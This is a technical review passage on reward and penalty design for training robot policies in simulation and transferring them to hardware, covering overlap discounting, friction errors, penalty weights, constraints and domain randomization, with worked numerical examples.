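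### Discounting reward earned with an overlap

Tang and colleagues accept that simulated parts will sometimes overlap, and make the learning algorithm rely less on episodes in which they do. They call the method a simulation-aware policy update. For each episode, it measures overlap as follows:

1. The program samples 1,000 points on the surface of the peg and inside it.
2. It works out where these points lie relative to the part with the hole.
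3. For each point, it finds the nearest place on that part's surface. If the point is inside solid material, the distance to the surface is the depth of the overlap.
4. It takes the greatest depth, d.

If d is more than 1 mm, the training code leaves the episode out of the policy update. Otherwise, it multiplies the episode's return G by a factor that shrinks as the overlap gets deeper:

discounted return = G × (1 − tanh(d/ε)).

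The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and ε sets how quickly the discount grows. With an ε of 1 mm, for example, the factor has these values:

| Greatest overlap | Share of the return that counts |
|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100% |
| 0.1 mm | 90% |
| 0.5 mm | 54% |
| 0.9 mm | 28% |
| More than 1 mm | None, and the episode is left out |

The paper defines d inconsistently, as the greatest depth in the description of the method and as the mean depth in the list of reward terms. The difference matters because one brief, deep overlap would hardly change the mean.

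With the multiplier, doubling all the task weights doubles every discounted return and leaves their order unchanged. If an engineer subtracts a penalty of λ × d instead, the extra task reward may outweigh the penalty, so the engineer has to tune λ again.

The discount still allows some exploits. Suppose a clean attempt that stops at the rim scores 3, and an insertion with a 0.5 mm overlap scores 10 before the discount. The discount lowers the overlapping insertion's score to 5.4, which is still higher than 3. A clean insertion would score the full 10, but the policy has to find one first.

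The method also works only when returns are positive. The same overlap would change a return of −10 to −5.4, which would improve the score. Tang and colleagues' main distance reward for insertion avoids this near the target because it is the negative logarithm of a distance, which is positive when the distance is small.

Leaving out an episode is milder than penalizing it, because the policy gains nothing from a deep overlap but isn't pushed away from the motion that caused it.

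### What the tests of the discount found

To test the method in simulation, Tang and colleagues trained peg-insertion policies in four ways: with no correction, with only the 1 mm cut-off, with only the discount, and with both. They tested each over five random seeds, with 1,000 trials per seed, and calculated the success rate under several limits on overlap, from less than 0.5 mm to no limit.

With both parts of the method, the success rate was 84.9% to 87.6% under every limit. The other three versions stayed below 40% both under the strictest limit and with no limit.

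This is good evidence that the full method helps training, but weaker evidence that the uncorrected policy was exploiting overlap. If that policy had exploited overlap successfully, its success rate should have been high when every insertion counted and much lower when only clean insertions counted, but it was low in both cases. Overlap may have disrupted its training in another way, for example through push-out forces that knocked the peg aside. It is also unclear why neither part of the method worked alone.

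Another of their tests shows a fault in the reward that the overlap correction could not fix. One version of the reward measured the distance to the target at four points along the peg's central axis. Turning a rectangular peg about that axis leaves all four points in place, so the reward is the same whether or not the peg lines up with its hole. Policies trained with this version succeeded in 15.4% of trials. When the reward compared points over the peg's whole surface with the target shape, the success rate was 88.6%. Both versions used the overlap correction.

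The robot trials did not compare policies with and without the overlap correction. They tested the complete system, with these results for insertion:

| Parts | At least partly inserted | Fully inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 52 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Gears | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Electrical plugs | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Parts that did not go in at all had nearly always slipped in the gripper, and parts that stopped partway had nearly always jammed against the sides of the hole. Both failures depend on friction, which the overlap correction does not measure. Tang and colleagues suggest simulating friction more accurately and giving the robot a sense of touch.

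They ran one comparison on the robot, but it tested a different part of the system, the action integrator. The policy normally commands a small movement from the arm's current position. If it commands 1 mm and joint friction holds the arm still, it may command the same 1 mm again without any effect. The integrator instead adds each command to the previous target, so the target moves to 1 mm, then 2 mm, then 3 mm, until the motors overcome the friction. In 60 reaching trials, the arm stopped about 2 mm from its target with the integrator, and much further away without it. The integrator corrects for a difference between simulated and real friction without changing the reward.

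### Grip strength and simulated friction

If simulated friction is too high, a policy can learn a grip that is too weak for the real object. Suppose two fingers hold a 1 kg object by its vertical sides. Its weight is 9.8 newtons, so the grip holds if

2 × μ × N ≥ 9.8,

where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force from each finger. With a μ of 1 in simulation, each finger has to press with 4.9 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.5, each has to press with 9.8.

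Suppose the reward at each step is 1 if the hand holds the object, minus an effort penalty of λ × N². For any positive λ up to about 0.042, the best simulated grip is the weakest one that holds, 4.9 newtons. Above that value, dropping the object scores higher than holding it. With λ at zero, every grip of at least 4.9 newtons scores the same, so the reward still does not favor a harder grip.

In the earlier example, raising the penalty on the vibrating gait made it score lower than the gait that didn't exploit physics errors. Here, no value of λ makes a 9.8-newton grip score highest, so the engineer has to lower the simulated friction, vary it during training, or add a reward for gripping more firmly than is necessary in simulation.

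Excess friction also allows badly placed grasps. Two fingertips can hold an object between them, ignoring its weight, only if the line joining them is within a certain angle of perpendicular to both surfaces. The tangent of that angle is the coefficient of friction, μ, so the limit is 45 degrees for a μ of 1 and about 27 degrees for a μ of 0.5.

A policy might therefore learn to pinch a box by two opposite sides with one fingertip well ahead of the other, so that the line between them is 40 degrees off perpendicular to those sides. The hand would reach this grip sooner and earn more reward for speed. On the real box the fingers would slide off, and squeezing harder would not help, because the sideways push would grow in the same proportion as the friction.

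### Slipping cardboard

Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, found that slipping was the main cause of failure on a real two-armed robot. In three tasks, the robot turned a 61 by 46 by 30 cm cardboard box, about a different axis in each task. In a fourth, it moved a bar to a target position. The researchers ran 40 trials per task.

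The policy learned by imitation, so nobody tuned reward weights to train it. A program generated thousands of variations of one human demonstration in simulation and kept only those that completed the task, and the policy learned to copy them. Many of them showed the robot recovering after it had strayed from the original motion.

The clearest results are for a task in which the robot tips the box over in less than half a second:

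| Training data | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration moved to new starting positions | 38% | 35% |
| Demonstration expanded with recoveries | 93% | 82% |

Dai and colleagues attribute the slipping mainly to differences in friction and in how the surfaces deform. The simulated box is rigid, but real cardboard compresses and its edges become rounder. They say this compression and rounding lower the effective friction and change the direction in which the box pushes back on the hands.

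In simulation, the friction coefficient for the box varied between 0.8 and 1.2. If the real value were 0.6, a grip just strong enough at 0.8 would have to be a third stronger. The study does not report measuring the real coefficient or repeating the simulation with a softer box, so it does not isolate the cause.

The drop from 93% to 82% is also weak evidence of a physics gap, because it is about four trials out of 40 and could be chance. The observed slips are better evidence. The recovery data did not correct the simulated friction, but it more than doubled the success rate on the robot, probably because the policy learned to continue after a contact went wrong.

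This case involves a physics problem but no weight-tuning failure. Still, the program kept examples because they succeeded in simulation, so a motion that worked only because the simulated cardboard had too much grip could end up in the training data.

### Limiting the reward for a spinning cube

Contact errors can also affect a reward based on an object's speed. Ma and colleagues trained a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The policy could not see the cube and relied on current and recent joint angles. On the real hand, the cube turned an average of 3.24 radians (about half a turn) with the human-designed training setup and 9.39 radians (about one and a half turns) with the best setup written by GPT-4.

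In simulation, a reward for this task can use the cube's exact rotation speed at each moment. That speed can be far too high if a fingertip sinks into the cube. Under the PhysX 4 rule for separating overlapping bodies, a 1 mm overlap with a 5-millisecond time step gives a push-out velocity of 0.16 m/s. If the finger stays still and the push acts 4 cm from the cube's axis, the cube turns at 4 radians per second, more than eight times the average speed of the best policy on the real hand.

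An engineer can limit the benefit of such a spike by capping the speed that earns reward:

rotation reward = w × min(ω, ω_max),

where ω is the cube's rotation speed in the desired direction, w is the reward weight and ω_max is the cap. For example, one policy might turn the cube steadily at 0.15 radians per second. Another might leave it still except for a false reading of 4 radians per second at one step in 20. With w at 1 and no cap, the second policy earns more on average, 0.20 per step compared with 0.15. With a cap of 0.5 radians per second, its average falls to 0.025, while the steady policy still earns 0.15.

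Lowering w would not have the same effect, because it would reduce both rewards in proportion. A cap does have a drawback, since the policy earns nothing extra for real rotation above the limit. It also leaves the contact error in the simulator, so a policy that used a small false push at every step to turn the cube at 0.5 radians per second would still earn the maximum reward.

### One developer's gripper

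In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) describes trying to train a small simulated arm to lift a cube in MuJoCo. The report shows how easily contact problems can be mistaken for reward problems. However, it covers only one developer's experience, and Frizza made several changes along the way and did not test the trained policy on hardware.

The simulated gripper used to sink deep into objects, so Frizza had made its contacts very stiff. During training, the simulation sometimes crashed when parts of the robot passed into each other. Frizza ended the episode whenever this happened, which also stopped the policy from earning further reward. The simulation still crashed occasionally, and in some of these crashes the gripper squeezed the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed.

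Replacing the gripper's detailed mesh with a simple box greatly reduced its overlap with the cube, even with the same solver and friction settings. Frizza also switched to MuJoCo's round friction cone and made the contacts stiffer sideways, which slowed the cube's slipping but did not stop it. Frizza could then return the other contact settings to their softer defaults, and crashes became very rare.

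The policy still did not learn the task until Frizza made the joint controllers less stiff, which reduced the arm's jitter. By then, Frizza had spent a lot of time adjusting reward weights and had added a reward for closing the gripper near the cube. Once the simulated robot worked properly, the policy learned best with the original rewards, and Frizza called the reward changes "red herrings". But the reward for closing the gripper had helped reveal the underlying faults in the simulation.

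## Penalty weights as corrections for simulator errors

When a policy shakes or slips on the real robot, an engineer will often raise a penalty and train again. The larger penalty then makes up for an error in the simulator. This approach is appealing because changing one number is much quicker than finding a fault in a contact solver. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, criticize it as an ad hoc process that engineers can repeat many times without a clear structure, and that moves the reward further from physical quantities such as efficiency.

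### Six common penalties

In the table, τ is a joint's torque, ω its speed and α its acceleration. The policy's command at step t is aₜ. For a foot on the ground, v is its sliding speed and F its contact force. Each sum is taken over the joints or the feet, multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the reward.

| Penalty | Formula | Exploit it can make unprofitable | Legitimate motion it also discourages |
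|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | Σ τ² | Shaking the legs with large, rapidly reversing torques | Pushing off hard, climbing, carrying a load |
| Joint acceleration | Σ α² | Vibrating on the spot | A quick step to stop a fall |
| Change of command | Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Reversals that only an ideal motor can follow | Fast corrections after a push |
| Foot slip | Σ v² | Sliding along on false friction | Pivoting on a foot, sliding safely on ice |
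| Impact force | Σ max(0, F − limit) | Stamping so that the simulator throws the robot upwards | Running, jumping, stepping down |
| Energy | Σ abs(τ × ω) | Moving the joints hard and fast without getting far | Accelerating, lifting the feet well clear of an obstacle |

Some of these penalties separate an exploit from good walking much better than others. A leg swing of 0.4 radians twice a second and a shake of 0.04 radians 20 times a second both reach a joint speed of about 5 radians per second. But the shake's peak acceleration is ten times higher, so its penalty on squared acceleration is 100 times larger.

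The usual penalty on changes of command does worse. If a policy sends commands 50 times a second that follow these two patterns, the average squared change is 0.0050 for the swing and 0.0029 for the shake, so the good motion gets the larger penalty. The formula in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a second part, (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)², which is large when the commands keep reversing. This part comes to 0.0003 for the swing and 0.0105 for the shake. With both parts, the penalty for the shake is 2.5 times the penalty for the swing. Kim and colleagues consider this term crucial for preventing motor vibration on real robots.

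Energy penalties also differ in which motor behavior they penalize. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) rewarded a small quadruped, the Minitaur, for distance and subtracted 0.008 times the energy its motors used. It did not tune that weight because training worked over a wide range of values. Its formula adds up the power of all the motors before taking the absolute value, so a motor delivering 10 watts and another absorbing 10 watts cancel out, while the version in the table counts them as 20 watts. A leg that presses hard without moving has zero joint speed, so neither version penalizes it, but the torque penalty does.

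The side effects can themselves cause failures on hardware. *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023) reports that the simulated robot tended to step close to the edges of difficult obstacles to save energy, and that this behavior is risky and does not transfer to the real robot.

### Weights that are too small or too large

If the penalty weight is below the threshold worked out earlier for the vibrating gait, the exploit still earns more reward than normal walking. The penalty may reduce the simulated robot's shaking without removing the exploit, leading the engineer to think the problem is nearly solved.

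A weight that is too large can stop the robot quite suddenly. Suppose the commanded speed is 1 m/s, the effort grows with the square of the speed v, and the reward is

exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) − λv².

The speed with the highest reward then depends on the penalty weight λ as follows:

| λ | Best speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.88 m/s |
| 1.0 | 0.76 m/s |
| 1.5 | 0.09 m/s |

Up to a penalty weight λ of 1.0, the robot only slows down. At 1.5 it shuffles, because the exponential term gives little reward for speeds far from the target, and the reward for walking at a normal pace no longer makes up for the effort penalty. An engineer who has raised the weight several times with only mild effects could cause shuffling with the next increase.

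A penalty can also be so large that it hinders training, even if the desired motion would still score highest. Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019), in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, trained a one-legged robot to hop by rewarding the height of its body. Some policies got stuck standing with the leg fully extended. A penalty on large forces made this more likely because the first clumsy hops lost more reward on landing than they gained in the air.

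One remedy is to phase in the penalties. Bjelonic and colleagues, who warn that "large penalties can stall gait discovery", multiply their energy and foot-impact penalties by a factor that rises from 0 towards 1. It typically reaches 0.5 after 500 training iterations and 0.94 after 2,000. But training then begins with almost no penalty on violent motion. Escontrela and colleagues' A1 robot learned to vibrate under such a reward, and a policy that has learned to vibrate may be hard to retrain to step.

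Small penalties may instead need more training time. Morgenstein advises training two to five times past apparent convergence because of how the learning algorithm uses its critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The policy learns mainly from errors in those predictions. Early on, the large task terms cause most of the errors, and the small penalties only start to matter once the critic predicts the task reward well. This is his experience from deploying robots, not a controlled result. Saving the policy at several points in one training run and trying each version on the robot would be a simple check. Longer training also gives the algorithm more time to find an exploit, so smoother motion in simulation would not be enough to show that the extra training helped on the robot.

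There is little direct evidence about the effects of individual weights. Kim and colleagues doubled the torque weight in one test and the smoothness weight in another, and each change improved the quantity it targeted, but they ran these tests only in simulation. The *Olaf* comparison was done on hardware, with and without a reward for softer footsteps, but it measured noise and didn't test whether an exploit had stopped. None of these studies isolates the effect of one penalty weight on a physics exploit on a real robot. That would require training policies in the same simulator with several values of one weight, using several random seeds for each value, and running them all on the robot.

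### Commands that a joint can follow

Bogdanovic and colleagues added a penalty on the policy's commands instead of the robot's motion. Their hopping robot has a two-jointed leg and moves only up and down. For each joint, the policy chooses a target angle and a stiffness, which together set the torque. A stiffness of 10 with a target 0.2 radians from the joint's current angle gives 2 newton-metres, and so does a stiffness of 1 with a target 2 radians away.

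A policy that depends on distant targets may work as well in simulation as one that doesn't, but it can be very sensitive to small differences in the robot. In early experiments, the team's policies also changed their outputs quickly. This worked very well in the simulator, which had no motor delay or flexible parts, but caused oscillations on the real hopper.

The added term compares each target with the angle that the joint has reached one step later:

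−k × ‖target(t) − angle(t + 1)‖².

Suppose a joint is at 0.50 radians, the target is 0.60 and the joint reaches 0.58. The trackable-position penalty is k × 0.02², or 0.0004k. If the policy gets the same movement from a target of 2.00 and a low stiffness, the penalty is about 2k. A penalty on the distance between the target and the joint's current angle would be 0.01k in the first case, and it would be zero only if the policy never commanded the joint to move. The trackable-position penalty is zero for any movement the joint can complete in one step, so it does not favour standing still.

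With the new term, the best simulated policies still hopped about equally well. The variable-stiffness policy now kept its targets close to the leg's actual path, lowering the stiffness just before landing and raising it sharply for the push-off. The fixed-stiffness policies hardly changed, because they can press on the ground only by commanding a target that the leg can't reach, so the term penalizes them for a legitimate push.

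The team evaluated six policies on the real hopper, one of which had variable stiffness. All six jumped many times in a row at the first attempt. The variable-stiffness policy lost the least height compared with simulation and jumped higher than the team had ever managed with that robot. The six exclude fixed-stiffness policies with a stiffness value of 6 or more, which were unstable, although the variable-stiffness policy went up to 10 without trouble.

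Bogdanovic and colleagues call the term crucial for transfer, but they do not report a hardware comparison with and without it, and the term had barely changed the fixed-stiffness policies that also worked. Their results therefore show that the whole method transfers well, but not how much the term contributed. The engineer still has to choose k. The term also uses the angle reached in simulation, so if the simulated motor responds too quickly, the simulated joint can easily reach a target that the real joint would fall short of.

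### Charging for penetration

Penetration is usually a fault that engineers try to remove, but a robot can also use it to learn. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, trained quadrupeds to climb, leap, crawl and squeeze through gaps. With solid obstacles from the start, a robot facing a high block could not find a way over it and got stuck there. The team therefore split the training in two:

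1. **Penetrable obstacles.** The robot can pass through the obstacles but pays a penalty for doing so. Each simulated robot gets harder obstacles when its penalty has been small and easier ones when it has been large. This stage takes about 12 hours.
2. **Solid obstacles.** Training continues for about 6 hours with normal collisions and without the penetration penalty.

To measure penetration, the program places points throughout the robot's body and checks which lie inside an obstacle. The penalty at each step is

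Σ (α₅ + α₆ × depth) × forward speed,

where the sum covers the points inside and α₅ and α₆ are weights. The hips and shoulders contain the motors, so they have more points and hitting an obstacle with them costs more.

The speed factor keeps the robot from reducing its penalty by moving faster. A robot moving at speed v through an obstacle of length L spends a time L/v inside it. If the penalty were a fixed amount c per second, the total would be cL/v, and the robot could halve it by doubling its speed. Multiplying by the speed makes the total cL at any speed. A robot that stops inside the obstacle incurs no penalty while stopped, but it loses reward for missing its target speed of around 1 m/s.

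The penetrable stage made a large difference in simulation. These are the success rates of policies that received exact information about the obstacles:

| Skill | Solid obstacles throughout | Penetrable obstacles first |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0% | 95% |
| Leaping | 0% | 82% |
| Crawling | 93% | 100% |
| Squeezing through | 86% | 100% |

Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single policy to copy these skills using a depth camera. In sets of ten trials, a real Unitree A1 climbed obstacles 40 cm high and leapt across 60 cm gaps 80% of the time, and crawled under a 20 cm barrier 90% of the time.

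The comparison shows that penetration helps a robot learn hard skills. It does not test how a policy would perform on hardware without the second stage, though a policy that had learned to cut through a corner in simulation would hit the corner on hardware. Tang and colleagues discounted overlapping assembly parts for a different reason: their simulator allowed overlap unintentionally, and they wanted the policy to learn less from it.

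The penalty weights still needed tuning for each skill. They ranged from 0.003 for squeezing through a gap to 0.06 for crawling, a factor of 20. The engineer also has to choose the threshold for harder obstacles and decide when to make them solid.

A similar penalty can keep a robot away from places where a small motor error matters a great deal. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) reports that a simulated humanoid tended to use the very edge of an obstacle when leaping. The researchers placed invisible obstacles in some of the terrain. They multiplied depth by speed for each body point inside these obstacles, added up the results, and subtracted 0.005 times the sum from the reward. The penalty corrects for motor errors that the simulated robot doesn't have, and an engineer who knew the size of those errors could size the invisible obstacles to match.

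### Limits instead of weights

A torque penalty reduces the reward even for torques that the motor handles easily, whereas a constraint has little or no effect below its limit. Many limits also have a physical meaning, and an engineer can read some of them from the robot's specifications.

Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for tracking the commanded speed, low torque and smooth commands. They turned everything else into 11 constraints, including joint limits, body contact, gait timing and foot slip. Training maximizes

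J + (1/t) × Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ),

where J is the return, Jₖ is the amount of quantity k that the policy produces, dₖ is its limit and t sets how sharply the limit acts. As Jₖ approaches dₖ, the logarithm falls ever more steeply. Its push away from the limit is ten times stronger at a distance of 0.01 than at 0.1.

The slip constraint limits the average speed of feet in contact with the ground to 0.2 m/s for quadrupeds. Kim and colleagues use an average because no robot can avoid every slip on slippery ground. The limit allows legitimate sliding, but it also allows the 11 mm/s creep of a loaded foot in a soft-contact simulator, so the constraint alone does not prevent a policy from exploiting that creep.

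The method produced walking policies for seven simulated robots, and the team tested the policies for two of these robots, Raibo and the Mini-cheetah, on hardware. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's joints exceeded their angle limits 0.7% of the time, their speed limits 0.1% of the time and their torque limits 0.2% of the time, well below the permitted 2.5%.

The team still had to do some tuning. They started by setting the torque weight inversely proportional to the robot's mass, but had to correct the result by a factor of between 0.2 and 6, depending on the robot. They also adjusted foot heights and other limits to each robot's size and shape. With some values of the method's own settings, the body's speed in unwanted directions reached 0.44 or 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

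Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, enforce limits by reducing future reward. At each step, the program finds the constraint with the worst violation and computes

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation).

The method then multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent violation exceeded it by 2 newton-metres, and p is 0.25. A torque of 4 newton-metres exceeds the limit by 1, half the largest recent violation, so δ is half of p, or 0.125. After ten consecutive steps like this, further reward counts for 26% of its normal value. Dividing by the largest recent violation removes the units, so torque and acceleration don't need separate weights to put them on the same scale.

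The value of p controls how strict a constraint is. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for body collisions and foot forces, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints. When p was 1 for every constraint, the simulated robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so hardly ever received a reward. Morgenstein advises engineers to make every constraint soft because "the hard constraints will hurt you". The *CaT* results support a milder version of this advice, since training succeeded with a few hard constraints.

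Chane-Sane and colleagues also measured on hardware how much a badly chosen limit can restrict useful motion. They trained Solo-12 to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Some of the constraints concerned style, such as keeping the body within 0.1 radians of level, and normally applied only on flat ground. Each method had four training runs and ten attempts per obstacle for each run:

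| Method | Average success on the robot | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Style limits only on flat ground, speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Style limits only on flat ground, speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |

A robot that must keep its body level can't tilt to climb a platform. The experiment switched several limits on or off together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one limit.

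The engineer still has to choose the limits, the values of p and the terrain on which each limit applies. Limits on contact force are also vulnerable to simulator errors because they depend on the force the simulator computes. A false spike of 60 newtons would exceed Solo-12's hard limit of 50 and could remove much of the future reward for a good step.

### Smoothness limits on the network

A penalty on changes of command counts every change, whatever the reason for it. A Lipschitz-constrained policy instead limits how strongly the network reacts to its inputs. For any two sets of sensor readings o and o′, its commands must satisfy

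‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ L × ‖o − o′‖.

If a policy's commands can change by at most L = 5 times the change in its sensor readings, noise of 0.01 can change the commands by at most 0.05. A push that changes the readings by 0.2 can still change the commands by up to 1, so the robot can react strongly to a real disturbance. The limit makes it harder for the policy to turn tiny changes in its readings into large command reversals, which an ideal simulated motor would follow and a real one would not.

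The limit does not rule out vibration, because a shaking robot's readings change rapidly and its commands may change with them. It also does not affect the motion of the simulated contacts.

The engineer has to choose L, the limit on how steeply the network's outputs can change with its inputs. The effect of L depends on how the inputs are scaled, since angles and speeds have different units. Training often enforces the limit only approximately, through a penalty on steep changes. That penalty needs its own weight, so this approach can replace several smoothness weights with one but doesn't always eliminate them.

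### An energy penalty in watts

The torque penalty and the energy penalty usually have separate weights, even though both stand in for the power that the motors use. Bjelonic and colleagues calculate that power from the motor's properties. The heat in a motor's windings is

τ² × R / (r² × k²),

where R is the electrical resistance, r the gear ratio and k the motor's torque per ampere. For the hip of Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped built at ETH Zurich, this comes to about 0.095τ² watts. At 20 newton-metres the hip loses 38 watts as heat, even if it does not move. If it turns at 2 radians per second, it also delivers 40 watts of mechanical power. The motor's properties therefore fix the balance between high torque and fast movement, which an engineer would otherwise have to tune.

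The energy term also accounts for power recovered during braking and for raising and lowering the robot's mass. To stop it from penalizing fast walking too heavily, the program divides the power by 1 plus the square of the commanded speed. The complete reward has four terms:

| Term | Weight for Tytan | Example at a command of 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking forward, sideways and turning speed | 0.2 | Up to +0.4 per step |
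| Energy | −0.00016 | −0.02 per step at 250 watts |
| Foot speed at touchdown | −0.1 | −0.05 for a foot landing at 0.5 m/s |
| Collisions and joint limits | −1 | −1 per step with a collision |

The touchdown term penalizes the highest foot speed over the last three time steps, so slowing the foot only at the moment of contact does not avoid the penalty. This discourages the robot from braking by hitting the ground, which wears the gears and makes noise. The term uses speed instead of the simulator's unreliable contact forces, although the program still has to detect the landing.

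Morgenstein warns that a robot rewarded only for speed and energy could learn an unnatural gait. With only two more terms in the reward, Tytan walked 6.1 km on one battery charge. Bjelonic and colleagues say they could keep the reward short because they first fitted the simulated joints to the real ones. This is consistent with the view that many penalties exist to correct for a poor simulator, but they did not compare the short reward with a long one in the same fitted simulator.

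ANYmal D used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier ANYmal C with an older controller. This comparison doesn't show that the energy term caused the reduction, because the robot version, the simulator and the reward all changed.

A penalty written in watts still needs a weight. Minimal, a 4.2 kg robot, uses far less power than Tytan, and its energy weight was eight times larger than Tytan's. The engineer also has to set the other three weights and how quickly the penalties phase in, and needs correct values for the motor's properties.

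In a test on ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues kept the four-term reward fixed and changed only the simulated joints. They trained one policy with the basic robot description, which has no motor model, one with an actuator network and one with the fitted joints. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, the robot with the first policy lost control within about three seconds, and a safety crane caught it. With the other two policies, it walked at about 0.85 m/s. At these weights, the energy and touchdown penalties did not make up for the missing motor model. Nobody retuned the weights for the first policy, so other values might have helped the robot walk.

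## How domain randomization changes which weights work

Domain randomization varies the simulator's physics between training episodes while keeping the reward function the same, so a motion has to score well under many versions of the physics. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the reward for an exploit without changing the physics. Randomization affects how large a penalty must be to remove an exploit, and how large it can get before the robot stops attempting the task.

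### Average reward over random worlds

Let ξ stand for the simulator's physics parameters, such as friction, mass and motor strength. The engineer chooses a probability distribution μ for them, and each random draw of ξ gives one simulated world. If J(π, w, ξ) is the return of policy π with reward weights w in that world, training looks for

π(w, μ) = the π that maximizes the average of J(π, w, ξ) over ξ drawn from μ.

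The highest-scoring policy now depends on both the weights and the distribution. Training code usually draws the simulation parameters ξ once per episode. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, warns that drawing new values at every time step would make returns vary far more and would typically require rebuilding the simulation each time.

Take the two gaits from the earlier example, with a reward of speed minus λ times effort. The honest gait walks at 1.0 m/s in every world with an effort of 2. The vibrating gait has an effort of 10, and it now reaches 1.3 m/s only in a fraction p of the worlds, where the contact artifact works. In the rest it doesn't move. Their average rewards are

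honest: 1.0 − 2λ
vibrating: 1.3p − 10λ.

With no penalty at all, the vibrating gait wins only if p exceeds 1/1.3, or about 0.77. With a penalty, it wins if λ is below (1.3p − 1)/8. The table gives the value that λ has to exceed for three strengths of the artifact:

| Share of worlds where the artifact works | Exploit reaches 1.3 m/s | Exploit reaches 1.6 m/s | Exploit reaches 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
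| 100% | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.375 |
| 70% | No penalty needed | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| 50% | No penalty needed | No penalty needed | 0.19 |

The last column matters most. In a single simulator, any λ large enough to remove the 5 m/s exploit is also above 0.5, where the honest gait scores worse than standing still. If the artifact works in only half the worlds, the honest gait scores highest for any λ between 0.19 and 0.5.

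Randomization can also make other penalties more useful. Suppose the vibrating gait makes the robot fall in the worlds where the artifact is missing, and the penalty for a fall is 1 on the same scale. With λ at zero, the gait wins only if p exceeds 0.87. In a single simulator where the artifact always works, the robot never falls, so the fall penalty does not discourage this exploit.

### Faults that every world shares

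The share p drops only if randomization changes the part of the physics that the exploit depends on. If the vibrating gait depends on the solver's push-out velocity but the engineer varies only the robot's mass, p stays at 1 and λ still has to exceed 0.0375.

Domain randomization probably often leaves some contact and solver settings fixed. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), engineers rarely randomize contact parameters other than friction, and they often choose values such as contact stiffness to make the simulation fast. Ma and colleagues made 13 parameters available for randomizing the Go1 quadruped, including friction, restitution (bounciness), masses, motor properties, pushes and gravity, but not the time step, the number of solver iterations or the cap on push-out velocity.

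*Before the Body Moves* (2026), on humanoid control, varies the contact solver's time constant between 0.015 and 0.03 and its damping ratio between 0.5 and 2 during training. This may change the size of a simulation artifact without removing it. If these are MuJoCo's settings of the same names, contact damping is inversely proportional to the time constant. A loaded foot that creeps at 11 mm/s with a time constant of 0.02 would then creep at about 8 mm/s at 0.015 and 16.5 mm/s at 0.03. Because the foot would creep across the whole range, a policy could still rely on it.

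A more thorough approach is to train in several physics engines at once. *PolySim* (2025) did this with a humanoid that copies a reference motion, then measured success in MuJoCo, which was not among the training engines:

| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Gym with randomized parameters | 10% |
| Isaac Sim with randomized parameters | 10% |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 10% |
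| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 100% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, while Genesis follows MuJoCo's soft-contact convention. An artifact of PhysX would therefore work in every world of the first three setups. If the fourth setup divided its robots evenly among the three simulators, the artifact would work in two thirds of the worlds. A 1.3 m/s exploit would then average 0.87 m/s, which is worse than walking without the artifact, but a 1.6 m/s exploit would average 1.07 m/s, which is still better.

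The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. A policy can fail in MuJoCo because it was not trained with soft contacts, even if it did not exploit errors in PhysX. The policies trained across engines also ran on a real Unitree G1 without further training.

Randomization can even introduce artifacts. In an example from the 2021 review, cubes stand side by side, and the program changes their sizes individually without moving them, so some lose contact and others intersect. Two 10 cm cubes with centres 10 cm apart just touch, but enlarging one to 11 cm creates a 5 mm overlap. Under the PhysX 4 rule, with a 5-millisecond time step, the push-out velocity is 0.8 m/s. A robot can likewise overlap the ground if the program lengthens its legs but starts it at the usual height. The review recommends choosing the random values so that every resulting scene is physically possible.

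### Policies that recognize their world

The calculation so far assumes that the policy uses the same gait in every world. A policy with memory can do better. Suppose p is 0.7. Vibrating everywhere averages 0.91 m/s, so honest walking wins. But a policy that can tell which world it is in could vibrate where that works and walk elsewhere, for an average of

0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.21 m/s.

The penalty weight needed to remove the exploit also rises back to 0.0375, whatever the value of p. In each world where the artifact works, switching to vibration adds 0.3 to the speed term and 8λ to the effort penalty, just as in a single simulator. If recognition were perfect, randomization would not protect against this exploit during training.

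Many robot policies have the necessary memory. The Go1's policy receives a short history of its measurements and commands, and the cube-turning hand uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Engineers add memory to help a policy adapt to different physics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), a recurrent policy trained to push a puck with a robot arm succeeded in 89% of trials with the real puck, and in 91% when a packet of chips was attached to the puck's underside to reduce its friction with the table.

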